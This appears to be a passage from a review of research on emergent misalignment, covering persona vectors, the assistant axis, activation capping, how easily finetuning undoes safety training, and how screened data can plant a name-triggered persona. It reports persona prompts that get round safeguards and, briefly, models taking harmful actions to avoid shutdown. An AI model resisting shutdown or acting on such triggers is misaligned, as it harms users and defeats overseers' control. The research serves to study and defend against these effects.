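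### Evidence against a complete switch

If finetuning simply replaced the assistant with a villain, the model should be about equally harmful on every subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it isn't. They gave finetuned models 822 real user prompts that a malicious speaker could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured its distance from the training data:

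distance = 1 − cos(h, m)

Here h is the original model's internal vector for the prompt and m is the average vector for the training prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew.

The figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which evens out a lot of variation, and for each model they reported the result from the layer with the strongest correlation. For three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which might itself make a harmful answer more likely.

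They also compared finetuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. Averaged over four models, the correlation was −0.75 after finetuning and −0.08 with the prompt. They concluded that the two are fundamentally different, but the results for individual models are less clear.

| Model | Finetuned on insecure code | Told to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.856 | −0.079 |
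| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.644 | −0.280 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 |

In Olmo, the prompt produced the same pattern as finetuning. The prompt's average correlation is close to zero mainly because Olmo and Gemma had strong correlations in opposite directions. The finetuned models are at least consistent with one another, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the importance of distance than against a change of persona.

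The format of the training data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that a direction that controls misalignment in one model may not control it in another. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction taken from the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

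Other studies find that the new persona isn't entirely coherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful finetuning may also weaken a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of the odd behaviour would come from losing a stable character rather than gaining a bad one.

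The evidence fits a partial shift in character better than a complete switch. Training strengthens features associated with a certain kind of speaker, and these features affect an answer more when the prompt resembles the training data. This is compatible with the speaker-based explanation, since a model can write as different speakers in different contexts.

It may be possible to predict how much a trait trained in one subject will spread to others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a trait appears in the subject used for training and in another subject. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the results for each pair of subjects fall close to a straight line, even across model sizes and families. The slope was 0.63 when training changed only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the top three. Finetuning only the top layers might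 therefore make a change of character spread less, though it would still spread somewhat.

### Persona vectors

Training data is an indirect way to change a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, change the model's internal vectors instead. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method can find the direction for a trait automatically from a description in ordinary language. For flattery, it works like this:

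1. A language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for flattery and the other for candour, and a set of questions that could bring out either.
2. The model under study answers the questions with each prompt, and a judge model removes answers that don't match the prompt.
3. The software averages the internal vectors over each answer, then subtracts one group's average from the other's:

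v = average h with the trait − average h without it

To steer the model, the software changes the vector at a chosen layer for every token:

h ← h + αv

The model flatters users more when α is positive and less when it is negative. The weights stay the same, so setting α to zero restores the original model. This makes steering one of the most reversible ways to change a model's character, but only someone who runs the model can use it.

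Steering can also impair a model's other abilities, because the same change applies when the model is solving an equation or filling in a form, and the direction isn't used only for flattery. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting a trait from a finished model lowered its MMLU score, and that stronger steering lowered it further. Subtracting one trait can also alter another, because their directions can overlap. The directions Nadaf found for recklessness, for example, had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the direction for acting as an assistant, where 0 would mean no overlap.

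Chen and colleagues' other method adds the vector for the unwanted trait during finetuning, so that the weights learn less of the trait. Suppose the training data would normally push the model three units towards flattery. If the software supplies those three units, the model already fits the flattering examples better, and training changes the weights less in that direction. After finetuning, the software stops adding the vector, and the model flatters users about as much as it did before.

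Adding the vector during training did less damage to general ability than steering the finished model. A model trained this way runs without steering, so nothing disturbs its activations on unrelated tasks. Training can also adjust the weights to compensate for the added vector, which isn't possible when steering begins after training.

According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-weight model away from the harmful persona during finetuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the weights changed to compensate for the subtraction. The experiment had only one run per condition, but the result fits the reasoning for adding the trait during finetuning rather than subtracting it.

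### The default assistant

Persona vectors treat one trait at a time. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the whole default character that post-training gives a model. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They also collected answers from each model in its normal state, and computed

assistant axis = average h as the default assistant − average h across the roles

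This closely matched the direction along which the roles differed most. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, near the default assistant, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The order was very similar in all three models.

Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered two pretrained models towards the assistant end, the models' completions more often described helpful people such as therapists and consultants. Post-training seems to build on these characters and add associations such as being an AI.

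Steering a finished model away from the assistant end made it more likely to lose its identity. When the prompt said it was a debugger, Qwen3 32B normally still gave its name as Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

A model can also drift along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, so a request for a checklist tended to bring it back.

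Moving away from the assistant end doesn't necessarily make a model harmful. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which steers the model only when it has moved too far:

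h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model is at 8, min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. If it has drifted to 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v to h, which brings the position back to 5. Constant steering would have moved the model in both cases.

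Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a model a persona to get around its safety training. Scores on four tests of ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence, hardly changed. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new tasks may be somewhat worse. Without capping, the persona prompts worked between 65 and 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly a quarter to a third.

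### Easily weakened, yet pulled back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that a small amount of finetuning can make a carefully trained model unsafe again, and that even harmless data can weaken its safeguards. A company that finetunes a model on its own documents could therefore unintentionally make it less cautious.

Ji and colleagues also found that models tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. At first this seems to conflict with the fragility of safety training, since a model that resists change ought to keep its habits. But the model has learned from two very unequal amounts of data. In Ji and colleagues' theory, when further training disturbs the model,

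|D_pre| × change on pretraining data ≈ |D_align| × change on alignment data

where |D| is the size of each dataset. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as the alignment stage, the same disturbance would affect the aligned behaviour 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with up to 13 billion weights on a set of example answers and saved copies along the way. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers produced less error than the reverse, in every combination they tried. They take this to mean that alignment is easier to undo than to add. However, some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

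In a second, more direct experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe replies were safer at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. All of these models were small, and the theory rests on a very simplified account of how a model stores text.

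Elasticity doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but wasn't broadly misaligned until they finetuned it on bad advice. The finetuning must therefore have done more than weaken safety training.

Good behaviour can return just as quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well against the wider misalignment, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but it was less effective against the original habit. That model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

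Much therefore depends on a model's default character, but someone who can finetune the model may be able to shift it with a few hundred examples. Shifting one trait while keeping the rest is much harder. A model may also act to preserve its current values or keep itself running. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that, in tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down.

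### What screening training data can miss

Checking the data before finetuning would catch a file full of insecure code, but it wouldn't necessarily catch everything that can change a model's character. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

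A screen can also fail because the effect of an example depends on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on a set of the old bird names, with every request coming from a user called Michael. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. When they added requests from other users, answered with current bird names, that figure rose to 72%, though the model rarely adopted the persona for anyone else.

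Clarke and colleagues suggest that the additional data removes an ambiguity. When every example includes both a question about birds and the name Michael, either could explain the old-fashioned answers. Once other users get modern answers to the same questions, only the name can explain the old-fashioned ones, and the model learns to associate the name with the persona. A reviewer who tested each part of the data separately would have found both nearly harmless.

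The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Adding clean examples to a problematic dataset raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the system prompt from the problematic examples. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to that of the untrained model. These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. A developer can check for it by testing the finished model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble each part of the training data.
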